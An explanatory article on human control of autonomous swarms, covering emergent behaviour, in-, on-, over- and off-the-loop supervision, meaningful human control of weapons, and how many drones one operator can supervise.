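# Human control of autonomous systems whose collective behaviour cannot be predicted

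## Emergent behaviour and the ways people supervise it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Some of these systems are groups, such as a few dozen drones searching a valley or a large team of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) dividing up a software project. What the group does depends on how its members respond to one another, and the people who launch it often cannot predict which member will do what. Engineers, lawyers, soldiers and philosophers disagree about whether people can control such a group, and about what would count as control. The question matters most for weapons, which governments have discussed since 2014 under a United Nations convention, but it also arises with robots that look for survivors. Some critics think the idea of a controlled autonomous system defeats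 itself, because a plain script could replace any system predictable enough for a responsible person to authorise.

### How local rules produce group behaviour

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions among the group's parts and is hard to infer from the parts alone. Ants are the standard example. *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) describes an experiment in which a bridge with two branches, one twice as long as the other, joined an ant nest to a food source. Each ant lays a chemical called pheromone as it walks, and tends to go where pheromone is strongest. The ants that happen to take the short branch both ways get home first, so the short branch is the first to have a complete trail. Later ants favour that trail and add to it. When both branches were open from the start, the colony settled on the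 short one in most trials, although no ant compared the two.

Bonabeau and colleagues also give the rule that programmers wrote for artificial ants, which search for short routes in software. Without its term for distance, which real ants do not use, the chance that an ant takes the short branch is

P(short) = Sᵏ / (Sᵏ + Lᵏ)

where S and L are the amounts of pheromone on the short and long branches and k sets how strongly the ants respond to it. With k = 2, a trail twice as strong draws four ants in five, and those four make it stronger still. Nothing in the formula mentions length. As IRIDIA's *Behavior of real ants*, a short explanation from a Brussels laboratory, points out, ants walk at about the same speed and lay pheromone at about the same rate, so it builds up faster on the shorter way round simply because that way takes less time to walk.

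The same rule can also lead a colony to choose the longer route. In 18 further trials, the experimenters opened the short branch 30 minutes after the long one, and the colony kept to the long branch, which already carried a trail. Programmers avoid this in simulated colonies by making the artificial pheromone evaporate faster than real pheromone, so that old trails fade before the whole colony settles on them. They adjust the evaporation rate for the whole colony rather than directing individual ants.

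Swarm robotics takes this way of working over into machines. A swarm, in the strict sense, is many machines that coordinate through local rules and signals, without a central controller. The usual list of its marks comes from a review by Brambilla, Ferrante and colleagues (2013), *Swarm robotics*:

- the robots are autonomous;
- they are situated in an environment and can act to change it;
- they sense and communicate only locally;
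- they have no access to central control or global knowledge;
- they cooperate on a task.

*Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2016) tested a swarm on open water. The robots could communicate over about 40 metres but could be more than 200 metres apart, so no robot could have had complete information about the group. The experimenters removed robots during an area-monitoring task to test whether the group could cope, and sporadic hardware failures in single robots did not disrupt the group's behaviour. Robots can also coordinate without radio through stigmergy, which *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) lists among the ways robots cooperate. In stigmergy, one robot changes something in its surroundings and another reacts to the change, as ants do with pheromone.

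Engineers normally treat an emergent property as a bug and remove it, but swarm designers want it. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) stress this difference in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, and it is why they think existing rules for robots do not go far enough. Getting the desired emergent behaviour is difficult. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) found no general method that explains how individual rules relate to group behaviour. A designer may know every rule and still have to run or simulate the swarm to learn what it does.

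### A swarm and a crowd of drones

Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, defines a swarm by its internal communication and coordination, and suggests the term "proto-swarms" for attacks that use many machines without them. If a hundred pilots each fly one drone by remote control and one pilot loses the link, the other drones carry on as before, whereas the neighbouring drones in a swarm would shift to cover the gap.

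Some writers use the word "swarm" more loosely. Verbruggen counts some centrally led groups as swarms because writers on military strategy do, but notes that many roboticists would not. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) also apply the word to centrally controlled systems in their title, *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*. According to Verbruggen, people can plan the behaviour of a centralised group more easily in advance, but the group suffers badly if it loses its leader. A decentralised group has no such weak point and needs less contact with its operator, but its behaviour is harder to predict.

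The best-known early demonstration took place in October 2016 over China Lake, California, where three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones. The US Department of Defense announced the test in January 2017 and said the drones had shown collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing", meaning that the formation reorganised itself as drones joined or left. William Roper, who directed the office behind the project, said the drones had no leader and shared "one distributed brain". According to *US DoD Releases Micro-Drone Swarm from Fighter Jets* (Ball, 2017), exactly how the drones would carry out a task was not decided before release.

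The announcement gives no figures on how often the coordination failed or how closely anyone had forecast it. The test therefore showed that a hundred cheap machines could coordinate after a rough launch, but it provided very little evidence about whether their operators could foresee the result. Perdix also doesn't fully match the list of marks. Roper said that every drone communicated with every other, which is hard to reconcile with purely local signals, though the difference may be slight among 103 drones flying in one small area. Strict swarms remained rare outside research for years afterwards, and in 2024 Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial deployment. In 2026 Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich described unmanned systems as increasingly deployed in defence and in search and rescue, often as swarms in their broader sense of the term.

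### In, on, over and off the loop

Roper added that humans would always be "in the loop". This is one of several terms for a person's role in a system's decisions, and an imagined mission can show how they differ. Thirty drones with heat cameras are searching a flooded valley for missing hikers. They divide the area among themselves, drop low to inspect warm spots, and can release a package with a radio and a blanket. A rescue coordinator sits in a van at the valley's mouth.

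With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the particular action. When a drone finds a warm spot, it sends a picture to the coordinator and keeps the package on board until the coordinator approves. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* likewise describes this arrangement as approval of each decision before anyone or anything acts on it. If all thirty drones find something within the same minute, one person has thirty pictures to review.

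With a human on the loop, the drones descend and release packages by themselves while the coordinator watches a live map and can stop them. If the coordinator does nothing, the drop goes ahead. To prevent a mistaken drop, the coordinator has to notice the mistake, understand it and press the stop button before the package falls.

A human over the loop sets goals, rules and limits for the whole system and does not follow its individual actions. Before launch, the coordinator draws the search boundary, ranks the riverbank above the upper slopes, forbids flight below 20 metres near the power line and sets every drone to return after 40 minutes. During the flight, the coordinator checks how much ground the drones have covered and may change the ranking, but does not decide which drone inspects which warm spot.

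A system that is off the loop, or "out of the loop" as many writers call it, acts with no human input or oversight after launch. The drones fly into the valley, lose contact behind a ridge, search until their time runs out and come back with their recordings. If a hiker's sister rings to say that the party left by the eastern path, nobody can tell the drones. In *A review of human swarm interaction*, Barca counts this kind of information, which the swarm's own sensors cannot supply, among the things an operator contributes, along with reasoning in messy situations and correcting failures.

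The drones and their local rules could be identical in all four versions. One mission can also combine versions, as when the coordinator approves each package but does not intervene in the flight paths. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence outlet, command arrangements for military swarms could likewise change between phases of an operation or differ by type of decision. Knowing that a person is in the loop is therefore of little use without knowing which decisions that person controls. Roper's assurance illustrates this, since nobody approved the individual manoeuvres of 103 drones that were making decisions collectively.

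"Over the loop" has no settled meaning. PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a guide from Singapore's data protection regulator, uses it for a supervisor who can take over when the system meets something unexpected, such as a driver using satellite navigation. That driver watches every turn and can ignore any of them, which most writers would call being on the loop. The regulator apparently saw room for confusion, because the second edition of PDPC's *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020) lists a clearer account of the phrase among its changes. *Principles into Practice*, a set of British training cards on military AI, uses the phrase for someone closer to the coordinator who draws boundaries. This person has strategic oversight without "granular control", and may have less ability to intervene than someone on the loop, or less information. AI Forum New Zealand calls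 a similar role, concerned with overall goals, "human-in-command".

### What can surprise a supervisor

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) distinguishes three qualities that affect how well anyone can supervise a machine and that people often confuse. Reliability is how consistently a system works without failing. Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what it will do. Understandability, which Roff and Moyes call "transparency", is how well a user can find out why it did something. A drone whose motors never fail is reliable even if nobody can say where it will be in ten minutes. The ants' rule fits on one line, so their behaviour is easy to understand, yet chance can still send a colony down the long branch. An image classifier may give the same answer to the same picture every time without its users knowing why.

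Predictability has two levels. Action-level predictability is how well an operator can predict the system's particular actions, and outcome-level predictability is how well the operator can predict that the results will fall within acceptable bounds. The rescue coordinator cannot name the drone that will search the north bank at ten past four, but may have good reason to expect the drones to cover nearly all of the valley and stay clear of the power line. *Swarm Robotics*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, defines emergence as group behaviour that nobody can predict from the rules of any individual robot. This definition still allows for prediction when other information is added to those rules. Someone who knows only a single ant's rule cannot predict which branch the colony will choose, but someone who also knows the lengths of the branches and the order in which they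 open can predict it correctly most of the time.

Surprises can come from the machine, as when a camera fails or the software contains an error, or from the environment, as when smoke drifts across the valley or a herd of deer looks like a party of hikers on a heat camera. They can also come from interaction among the machines, even when every drone works as designed in conditions its designers expected. Suppose each drone flies towards any warm spot that a neighbour reports. The rule is sensible for one drone, but a group of thirty may all end up circling a campfire while the rest of the valley goes unsearched. An engineer who tested the drones one at a time would find a broken camera but not this problem. Winfield and colleagues therefore adopt a safety checklist with separate entries for harm from individual robots and harm from the swarm's emergent behaviour. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote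 a similar concern from the record of a 2016 diplomatic meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, which warned that unpredictability could grow where several systems or swarms interact.

Roff and Moyes add that predictability never depends on the technology alone. Commanders are less able to foresee results as the surroundings become more complex, the area wider and the operation longer. This is a reason to set operating limits, which are bounds on the area, duration, targets, numbers or force within which a system may act by itself. Most of these limits reduce the range of situations the machines can encounter, but only a cap on numbers directly limits how many machines can interact.

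### Meaningful human control

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli credit Article 36, a London group that works on weapons policy, with introducing the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In their 2016 paper, Roff and Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, base the demand for such control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise means that having a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control.

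Beyond that, there is little agreement on what "meaningful human control" means. Article 36 asks for control over individual attacks, while others apply the phrase to the technology or to the wider situation. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". Roff and Moyes accept the vagueness and use "meaningful" to mark where policymakers still have work to do.

*What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, another of the British cards, takes up a more exact definition that the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered in 1984. On his definition, A controls B when A can bring about "whichever of B's normal range of states A wants B to be in". Control therefore requires an intention and the power to carry it out. Following the ethicist Deane Baker, the card adds that control also requires knowledge. A user who does not know that a device has an off switch does not control it, even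 if the switch works. Control need not be total, but someone who can steer left or right with an unmarked dial, without knowing how far, has only "bare control".

Under Dennett's definition, whether someone controls a swarm depends on how its states are described. In the same flight of thirty drones, the coordinator in the van needs only three working commands if the states are "searching the riverbank", "searching the slopes" and "coming home", but controls almost nothing if the states are the drones' positions. The definition also refers to a *normal* range of states, and emergent behaviour is troubling partly because a group may leave the range its operators had in mind, where the commands may not work.

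In most accounts of meaningful human control, these ideas become conditions. The person must understand the goal, the technology and the setting, have time to act while that knowledge is still current, and have a means to intervene. Roff and Moyes also require technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, and people who are accountable for the result. Their condition on time is permissive, since "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they allow another machine to intervene when a system acts faster than people can react.

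The law of war adds requirements when autonomous systems are used as weapons. The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks that they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes checking targets, choosing less harmful means and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

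Roff and Moyes read the duty of precaution in Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions as requiring human beings to exercise judgment about each attack. They concede that the law does not fix how far a single "attack" may extend in space or time. For a swarm that spreads over a whole district and strikes for hours, how much one human judgment has to cover therefore depends on how "attack" is interpreted.

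## The argument that a system predictable enough to authorise is redundant

Anyone who judges a swarm's attack before launch has to predict something about it, and so does a rescue coordinator who sends thirty drones up a valley. Authorisation is a responsible person's decision, before use, that a system may operate in a given setting. It seems to require foresight, but the more the person can foresee, the less the machine seems to contribute. The redundancy argument turns this suspicion into a dilemma:

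1. A responsible person may authorise a system only if that person can predict what it will do.
2. An autonomous system is worth having only because it does things that its operator could not have specified in advance.
3. Whatever an operator can predict, the operator could have specified in advance, in a script.
4. So an autonomous system is either too unpredictable to authorise or no better than a script.

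A script here is a sequence of actions that someone fixes before launch. The conclusion follows only if "predict" has the same meaning throughout the argument, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does.

### Where the argument comes from

The two halves of the dilemma usually appear separately, but Ilachinski (2017) comes close to stating both in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a study for the American research organisation CNA. On his account, an autonomous system, unlike an automated one, must respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. He also quotes the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires them to "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Together, these requirements mean that the machine must behave as expected even in situations nobody foresaw. Ilachinski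 concludes that existing tests cannot certify such machines, because nobody can test every state of the system in every environment. He asks for new standards and does not conclude that the machines are pointless.

The ethicist Wendell Wallach claims that a predictable machine is nothing new by comparing it to a missile in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which grew out of his testimony to a diplomatic meeting in Geneva in April 2016. He imagines Big Dog, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, carrying explosives to a set of coordinates and blowing up there. He calls this a "dumb" autonomous weapon and compares it to a cruise missile, which commanders can do little or nothing to redirect after launch. He warns that a campaign to ban such weapons would soon converge with campaigns against cruise and ballistic missiles. Wallach is concerned with how to draft a treaty, but his comparison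 can be extended to the redundancy argument. If a predictable autonomous weapon is in effect a missile, an army that already has missiles gains nothing from it.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because cruise missiles and torpedoes have long had some autonomy, though very limited, in how they approach a target, as Robert Sparrow noted in *Killer Robots* (2007). The officer who launches one chooses where it will strike, but not each turn on the way. A ballistic missile, which coasts for most of its flight, is much closer to a script. If anyone can responsibly authorise a cruise missile, people already authorise machines whose particular actions they could not list.

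Darryn Reid, a scientist at Australia's defence research agency, defends a very strict version of the second premise. He argues in *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments* that a machine is autonomous only to the extent that it copes with situations nobody could have predicted. He found in 2016 that the number of deployable autonomous systems was "precisely zero" by that standard.

The second premise seems more or less plausible depending on what "autonomous" means. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur quoted by Corvinák (2025), reserved the word for systems that can operate in dynamic and less predictable environments, and called those in structured settings automated. Ilachinski's longer report, published by CNA (2017), likewise describes "automatic" systems as ones with scripted responses. If an autonomous system handles the unforeseen by definition, calling a predictable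 one redundant adds little to the definition. Wallach found that definitions varied even more among the parties in Geneva. The British delegation held that autonomy implies nearly human capabilities, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted any machine that performs a task without immediate human intervention. On the campaign's definition, a script that runs unattended is autonomous and may be useful. The argument is worth testing only on a definition that doesn't settle the matter, such as a machine that selects its own actions.

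### What a system gains by sensing before it acts

Some elementary decision theory helps to separate what is right in the argument from what is wrong. Let I be what the operator knows at authorisation, S what the system senses later, and A the action it then takes. Let u(a,S) be how good action a can be expected to be, given what the system has sensed. An operator who writes a script has to choose one action for all possible readings, and does best with the one that has the highest average value. A system that senses first can choose the best action for each reading. The decision value of delegating the choice is the difference:

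E[maxₐ u(a,S)] − maxₐ E[u(a,S)]

Here E is the average over all possible readings, weighted by their probability given I. The difference is never negative, because a system that is free to choose could always take the scripted action. It is zero if one action is best for every possible reading.

Suppose the operator can work out from I alone exactly what the system will do. Then nothing the system senses changes A, so the operator can write A down before launch as a script, and the system gains nothing from sensing. The redundancy argument is correct insofar as a system that benefits from what it senses must act in ways its operator cannot fully foresee.

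But authorisation may require much less than knowledge of A. The person in charge may ask only that

P(outcome acceptable | I) ≥ 1 − ε

Given what the operator knows, the chance of an acceptable outcome must be at least 1 minus a small tolerance, ε. Many different actions can lead to acceptable outcomes, and the operator need not know which of them the system will take. This condition requires the operator to predict whether the outcome will be acceptable, but to write a script the operator would have to predict the system's actions. The first premise is plausible about outcomes and the third is true of actions, so the dilemma works only if one overlooks the difference between predicting outcomes and predicting actions.

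It is possible to predict who will win a game without being able to predict the moves. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Ilachinski recounts that its 37th move in the second game stunned Lee so much that he left the room for 15 minutes. The programmers themselves did not know the rules by which the program chose its moves. As the third premise implies, anyone who could have predicted that move could have played it. Yet a spectator can be almost certain that a modern Go program will beat a human champion without being able to suggest a single good move.

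### One survivor in eight cells

Suppose the coordinator divides a valley into eight cells. One survivor is equally likely to be in any of them, and the batteries allow a thorough search of only one cell. A scripted drone flies to a cell the coordinator picked before launch and finds the survivor 1 time in 8. A sensing group first spreads out and compares faint heat readings, then gathers over the most promising cell. Assume it finds the survivor 95 times in 100. If a find counts as 1 and a failure as 0, delegation is worth 0.95 − 0.125 = 0.825, or more than 80 extra finds per hundred searches.

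The group is equally likely to end up in any of the eight cells, so the coordinator's uncertainty about its final position is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the maximum for eight cells. This means it takes three yes-or-no questions to single out one cell. The coordinator can still be nearly sure that the group will stay inside the search area, because all eight cells lie within it and each drone turns back at the boundary. If the boundary control fails once in 1,000 flights and the coordinator will accept one failure in 100, the group meets that limit.

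It is harder to predict whether the scripted drone will find the survivor than whether the group will. A coordinator who forecasts that the group will succeed will be right 95% of the time. The best forecast for the scripted drone is that it will fail, which is right only 87.5% of the time.

A coordinator could still insist on being able to name the destination. The group would then have to go to the named cell often enough to satisfy the coordinator, even when its readings pointed elsewhere. If mistaken readings are spread evenly over the other seven cells, the best that the group can do is as follows:

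| Chance that the group goes to the cell named in advance | Chance that it finds the survivor |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 100% | 12.5% |

In the last row, the group behaves like the scripted drone. Limits on where the group may go reduce its chance of finding the survivor far less. If the coordinator closes one cell completely, perhaps because a power line crosses it, the group still finds the survivor about 83 times in 100.

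The numbers are invented, and a real group may gain less than the formula allows, because the formula assumes the best possible action for every sensor reading. If all the drones end up over a campfire, a script that ignored the sensors would do better. CNA cites a theorem that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A group that is good at searching flooded valleys is good at it because its rules suit flooded valleys. Before authorising the group somewhere else, the coordinator has to judge whether its rules suit that place too.

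### What the person in charge has to foresee

In his Geneva statement, *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) defines a weapon as predictable when, within the limits of its task, the anticipated behaviour occurs and produces the intended result. The definition combines two levels of predictability, behaviour and result. They often go together, but not in his story about the robot Big Dog. While the robot is walking to its coordinates, the military outpost there becomes a makeshift hospital. The robot does exactly what its operator predicted and blows up the wounded. A machine that could detect the change and stop would be less predictable in its actions but much safer to authorise. Wallach draws a different lesson, that a strong standard of human control would require a last-minute inspection of the site.

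Wallach also says that predictability is a matter of degree, since only the laws of physics are absolutely predictable, and that people often measure risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. A ballistic missile that malfunctions as often as a machine gun is therefore riskier, and a failure rate that is tolerable for the gun would be reckless for the missile. Even a tiny ε may be too large. Defense One (2015) warned that autonomous weapons might work perfectly 99.99% of the time and fail quite badly in the rest. Over 10,000 independent uses, such a weapon has a 63% chance of failing at least once. Members of a swarm usually run the same rules, so their failures are not independent, and a single unfamiliar situation can make them all fail together.

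Setting a separate tolerance for each level of harm therefore makes sense, with the tolerance for the worst outcomes very close to zero. Reid, taking investors as his model, similarly recommends hedging first against outcomes that nobody can bear, then taking chances where failure is bearable. He adds that a system's good average performance does not help if its owners cannot withstand its first failure. The rescue coordinator can follow this advice by putting keeping the drones away from the power line ahead of almost everything else, while letting them waste an hour over the wrong cell.

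Research on swarms seems to challenge all of this. In the longer CNA report, Ilachinski writes that there is "an irreducible uncertainty" in the effect that any change, however small, will have on a swarm's overall behaviour. He is discussing an operator who switches a swarm from one algorithm to another or adjusts a parameter, not whether anyone can predict a swarm's behaviour at all, and he does not say how large the uncertainty is. The coordinator's 3 bits of uncertainty are also irreducible until the drones take their readings, but they do not prevent authorisation. To do that, the uncertainty would have to concern whether the outcome is acceptable, and it would have to exceed the tolerance. Ilachinski's claim does create a problem for supervisors, because someone who authorised a swarm with one set of parameters and changes them during the mission cannot assume that the original judgement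 still applies.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made a more threatening claim in 2016. It said it would be difficult to know beforehand whether a collective's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission (quoted in Hälterlein, 2025, *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*). Where this claim about outcomes is true, the operator has no sound basis for the probability that authorisation requires, and the swarm is unfit to be authorised even if it would be extremely useful. But this objection depends on evidence about particular swarms, and better evidence could overturn it, whereas the redundancy argument is supposed to hold however good the evidence becomes.

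An operator who knows little can be very confident, so a high value of P means nothing unless tests or experience support it. Such evidence is hard to get. Wallach points out that each corrected error and each new feature can change a system's behaviour, requiring further testing, and that nobody can retest a system that is constantly learning. The operator therefore has to base the probability on evidence from the version that will fly, in conditions like those it will meet.

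### Benefits that do not depend on surprise

The second premise, that autonomy is valuable only for doing what nobody could specify, omits many of the reasons people want autonomous systems. The Defense Science Board said autonomy can help when decisions must be fast, data are plentiful or varied, communications are intermittent, coordination is complex, or missions are dangerous or long. Ilachinski adds that it can ease the limits that workload, fatigue and stress place on people.

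Defenders of the redundancy argument can accept some of these benefits without weakening their argument, because a scripted drone also keeps people out of a burning building and doesn't get tired. If keeping people out of danger and working without fatigue were the only reasons for autonomy, a script would often be enough.

A script is a weaker substitute for autonomy when the autonomy saves people planning. CNA distinguishes tasks in which the operator's mental effort stays the same however many robots there are from tasks in which it grows faster than the number of robots, because what each robot should do depends on the others. An operator can give the single command "Search this valley" to three drones or three hundred. To script thirty drones, someone would have to write thirty flight plans and make sure the drones didn't collide. Even if autonomous drones flew exactly as a planner with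 enough time would have directed them, they would have saved that planner a great deal of work.

Sometimes an operator could predict the system's choice in principle, but not fast enough. Wallach notes that states already use autonomous defences against incoming missiles, including the American Aegis system and Israel's Iron Dome, and expects any ban to make an exception for them. Given the radar data and an afternoon, an engineer could probably work out when such a system would fire. During an attack, however, the data arrive only moments before the system has to act, so nobody could have included its choice in a list of actions written the day before.

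A defender of the argument might reply that the engineer's rule for launching in response to radar data is a script. But "script" then no longer means a fixed sequence of actions. A machine that follows such a rule senses and responds, so it is a simple autonomous system rather than a replacement for one.

Prediction can also take as much work as the task itself. A delivery firm could run a colony of artificial ants overnight and give its drivers the short route it found. The drivers could follow that route without the ants, but the firm would not have had it without running the colony. This also makes control easier, since a manager can check the route before anyone sets off. However, it works only if the roads stay much as they were overnight. In less stable surroundings, running the system in advance may be of little use because, as Reid emphasises, even a fully deterministic system can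 be unpredictable when tiny disturbances change its later behaviour.

The formula leaves out remote control by a person, a common alternative to both scripts and autonomy. A pilot watching a drone's video also knows much of what the drone senses. An autonomous drone has an advantage over that pilot when the link fails, when a delay would cause harm, or when there are more drones than pilots. A single autonomous drone with a good connection and plenty of time may have almost no advantage, although its behaviour would be no more predictable than in those cases.

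### When the delegated choice decides what is acceptable

The coordinator can authorise the search flight without knowing which of the eight cells the drones will fly to, because all eight are permissible destinations. The drones may fly to the wrong cell and find no one, but that error is acceptable in a search.

Suppose instead that the drones carry weapons, and that the area contains eight people, one of them an enemy fighter. The group picks out the fighter 95 times in 100. The boundary is as reliable as before, but it no longer protects bystanders, because all eight people are inside it. One strike in twenty hits someone whom the law protects. Whether the outcome is acceptable depends on which person the group selects, and the operator has delegated that choice. The operator can still forecast a 95% success rate, but limits on area or duration cannot bring the chance of an unlawful strike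 below the group's error rate unless they also change who might be there.

Here the redundancy argument regains much of its force. A script cannot tell a fighter from a civilian who has walked into the same street, so the operator needs the machine's judgement, and everything that matters about the outcome depends on it. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for the Geneva meeting, Suchman (2016) holds that autonomy is lawful only if the machine understands the situation around it and attacks only lawful targets. This understanding is hard to specify beforehand because a person's status can change within seconds. No target list drawn up at launch could include the moment when someone drops a rifle, for example, and Ilachinski asks whether an AI will recognise an enemy's signs of surrender.

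One solution is to use these systems only where every choice available to them is acceptable. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* considers weapons that attack only unmanned submarines as a possible exception to a ban, and leaves open the case of a combat zone with no civilians. A strike in such places resembles the search, since the operator need not know which target the system will choose. Another solution is to have the system hold fire when its confidence is low. This reduces wrongful strikes, but it relies on the system's estimate of its uncertainty, which may be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations. Wallach prefers that a person approve each attack in real time, which returns the troubling decision to the operator but loses some of the speed that made delegation attractive.

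Commanders can also accept the error rate if tests show that it is low enough, and they already do something similar with soldiers. An officer who sends out a patrol cannot predict whom the soldiers will judge to be hostile, and if that ruled out authorisation, nobody could send out patrols. Wallach expects strategists to accept the risks of less powerful autonomous weapons, particularly since humans are often unreliable too. The usual reply is that soldiers understand the law they apply and can answer for their decisions. That may well be a good reason not to delegate the choice to a machine, but it is about responsibility and would apply even if the machine's choices were easy to predict.

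A swarm's collective behaviour may be unacceptable even if each drone's choice is sound. Suppose each drone may strike a vehicle if the expected harm to bystanders is proportionate to the military advantage. One strike on a truck would be proportionate, but if a dozen drones strike it within a few seconds, the combined harm may be excessive, even though each drone followed its rule and identified the target correctly. Testing drones individually would miss this problem. A cap on the total force the group may use would limit the damage without anyone having to predict which drones will fire, but it would not ensure that the truck was a lawful target.

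## Supervision during operation: approving or stopping each action

The most familiar way to check that a swarm's targets are lawful is to have a human operator approve each strike, or watch the drones and stop them when something looks wrong. The operator can judge each proposed strike when it appears on the screen, using everything the sensors have picked up since take-off, and so does not need to predict at launch what the swarm will do. The redundancy argument therefore has little force against this kind of supervision, as long as the operator can keep up.

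### What a person adds

A supervisor may know things that the machines cannot sense, as the rescue coordinator does after the hiker's sister calls. An officer may know that an unmarked truck belongs to a relief agency. People also make different mistakes from machines, so a second look can catch errors. The armed group in the earlier example picks out the wrong person 5 times in 100. If an operator recognises four in five of these mistakes and blocks the strikes, 1 wrongful strike in 100 remains. The benefit shrinks if the operator sees only the blurred image that misled the machine.

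Approving each action also makes it clear who decided. An operator who approved one strike can explain why that person was a target at that moment, while a commander who authorised a mission of several hours can explain only why it seemed acceptable overall. But an operator who did not understand the situation cannot explain the strike, and may take the blame for a decision the machine in effect made.

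Approving actions one at a time works less well when the harm comes from their combination, as with the dozen strikes on one truck. A supervisor who watches the whole map is more likely to notice all the drones converging on one place, but has less attention for each drone.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on people working with swarms in emergencies, ties meaningful control to what operators can see, how the display shows uncertainty, whether they can contest and override the system, and how their organisation judges their decisions. A swarm's supervisor also needs a communication link that carries each command, and must know what the command will do when it arrives.

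### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers estimate the number of machines that one person can handle with a measure called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it once. Then

machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a machine can run for 50 seconds by itself and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to five others before returning to it. One person can therefore handle six machines, and 50 machines need nine people. If the pictures the operator must check are harder to interpret and each machine needs 20 seconds of attention instead, one person can handle only three machines, and 50 machines need 17 people.

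Even these figures are too favourable, because they apply only if the machines need help in an orderly rotation. If the lengths of the gaps and interactions vary at random around the same averages, the standard queueing model gives each of the six machines an average wait of about 14 seconds, although the operator is idle nearly a fifth of the time. The wait is much longer when many machines need help at once. If thirty rescue drones all send a picture within the same few seconds and each picture takes 10 seconds to review, the last drone waits five minutes.

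A designer can raise the fan-out by building machines that need less attention. One person could handle all 50 machines if each could run for 490 seconds between interactions, but each would then act unwatched for more than eight minutes at a time. This may be acceptable for a drone photographing a roof. But if the purpose of supervision is to judge each use of force, longer intervals between interactions help only if the machine uses no force during them.

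*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used fan-out theory to estimate a suitable fleet size, then tested how well pilots kept track of fleets of different sizes. Six experienced drone pilots wore headsets that showed a miniature three-dimensional city, in which simulated drones inspected five buildings. The experimenters froze each seven-minute mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening and what would happen next.

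| Drones | Awareness of drones' status (0 to 1) | Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | Workload (1 to 10) | Points inspected per drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 4.17 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 5.83 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 6.33 | 32.1 |

The largest fleet inspected about 480 points in total and the smallest about 200, so larger fleets did more work even as the pilots lost track of the drones. The pilots' knowledge of the mission declined much less than their knowledge of individual drones. With only six pilots, small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the pilots' accounts fit the pattern. One said he could improve the drones' routes when the fleet was small, but his priority with a large fleet was to keep everyone safe. Another called five drones comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

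Fan-out also treats each machine as a separate job, although in a swarm one drone's failure changes what its neighbours do. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that the limit varies widely with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour. In the study, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and were asked the colour of the one that vanished. Changing the number of drones by two or four between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the number rose by eight or more, people did worse than when the previous clip had shown the same number. A real swarm can change size this abruptly when a second group joins it. But the task tested only whether people could keep track of many moving objects, and software could easily report a missing drone.

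Supervising a swarm may take a team. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five large field experiments in OFFSET, a swarm programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The team divided the work among a commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's health, a field operations officer and support staff. The commander planned and adjusted the mission but did not command the swarm directly. With this arrangement, no one person has to do everything, but a warning from the engineer may have to pass through someone else before it leads to a command.

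### Time to act and a link to act through

A supervisor on the loop can prevent a mistake only by acting quickly enough. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers its last 200 metres in 10 seconds, and a command to stop must reach it early enough for it to turn away. If five drones approach different targets at the same time and each target takes 10 seconds to judge, the supervisor can properly assess only one. A button that stops all five drones would still work, but if only one strike were a mistake, it would also call off the four legitimate ones.

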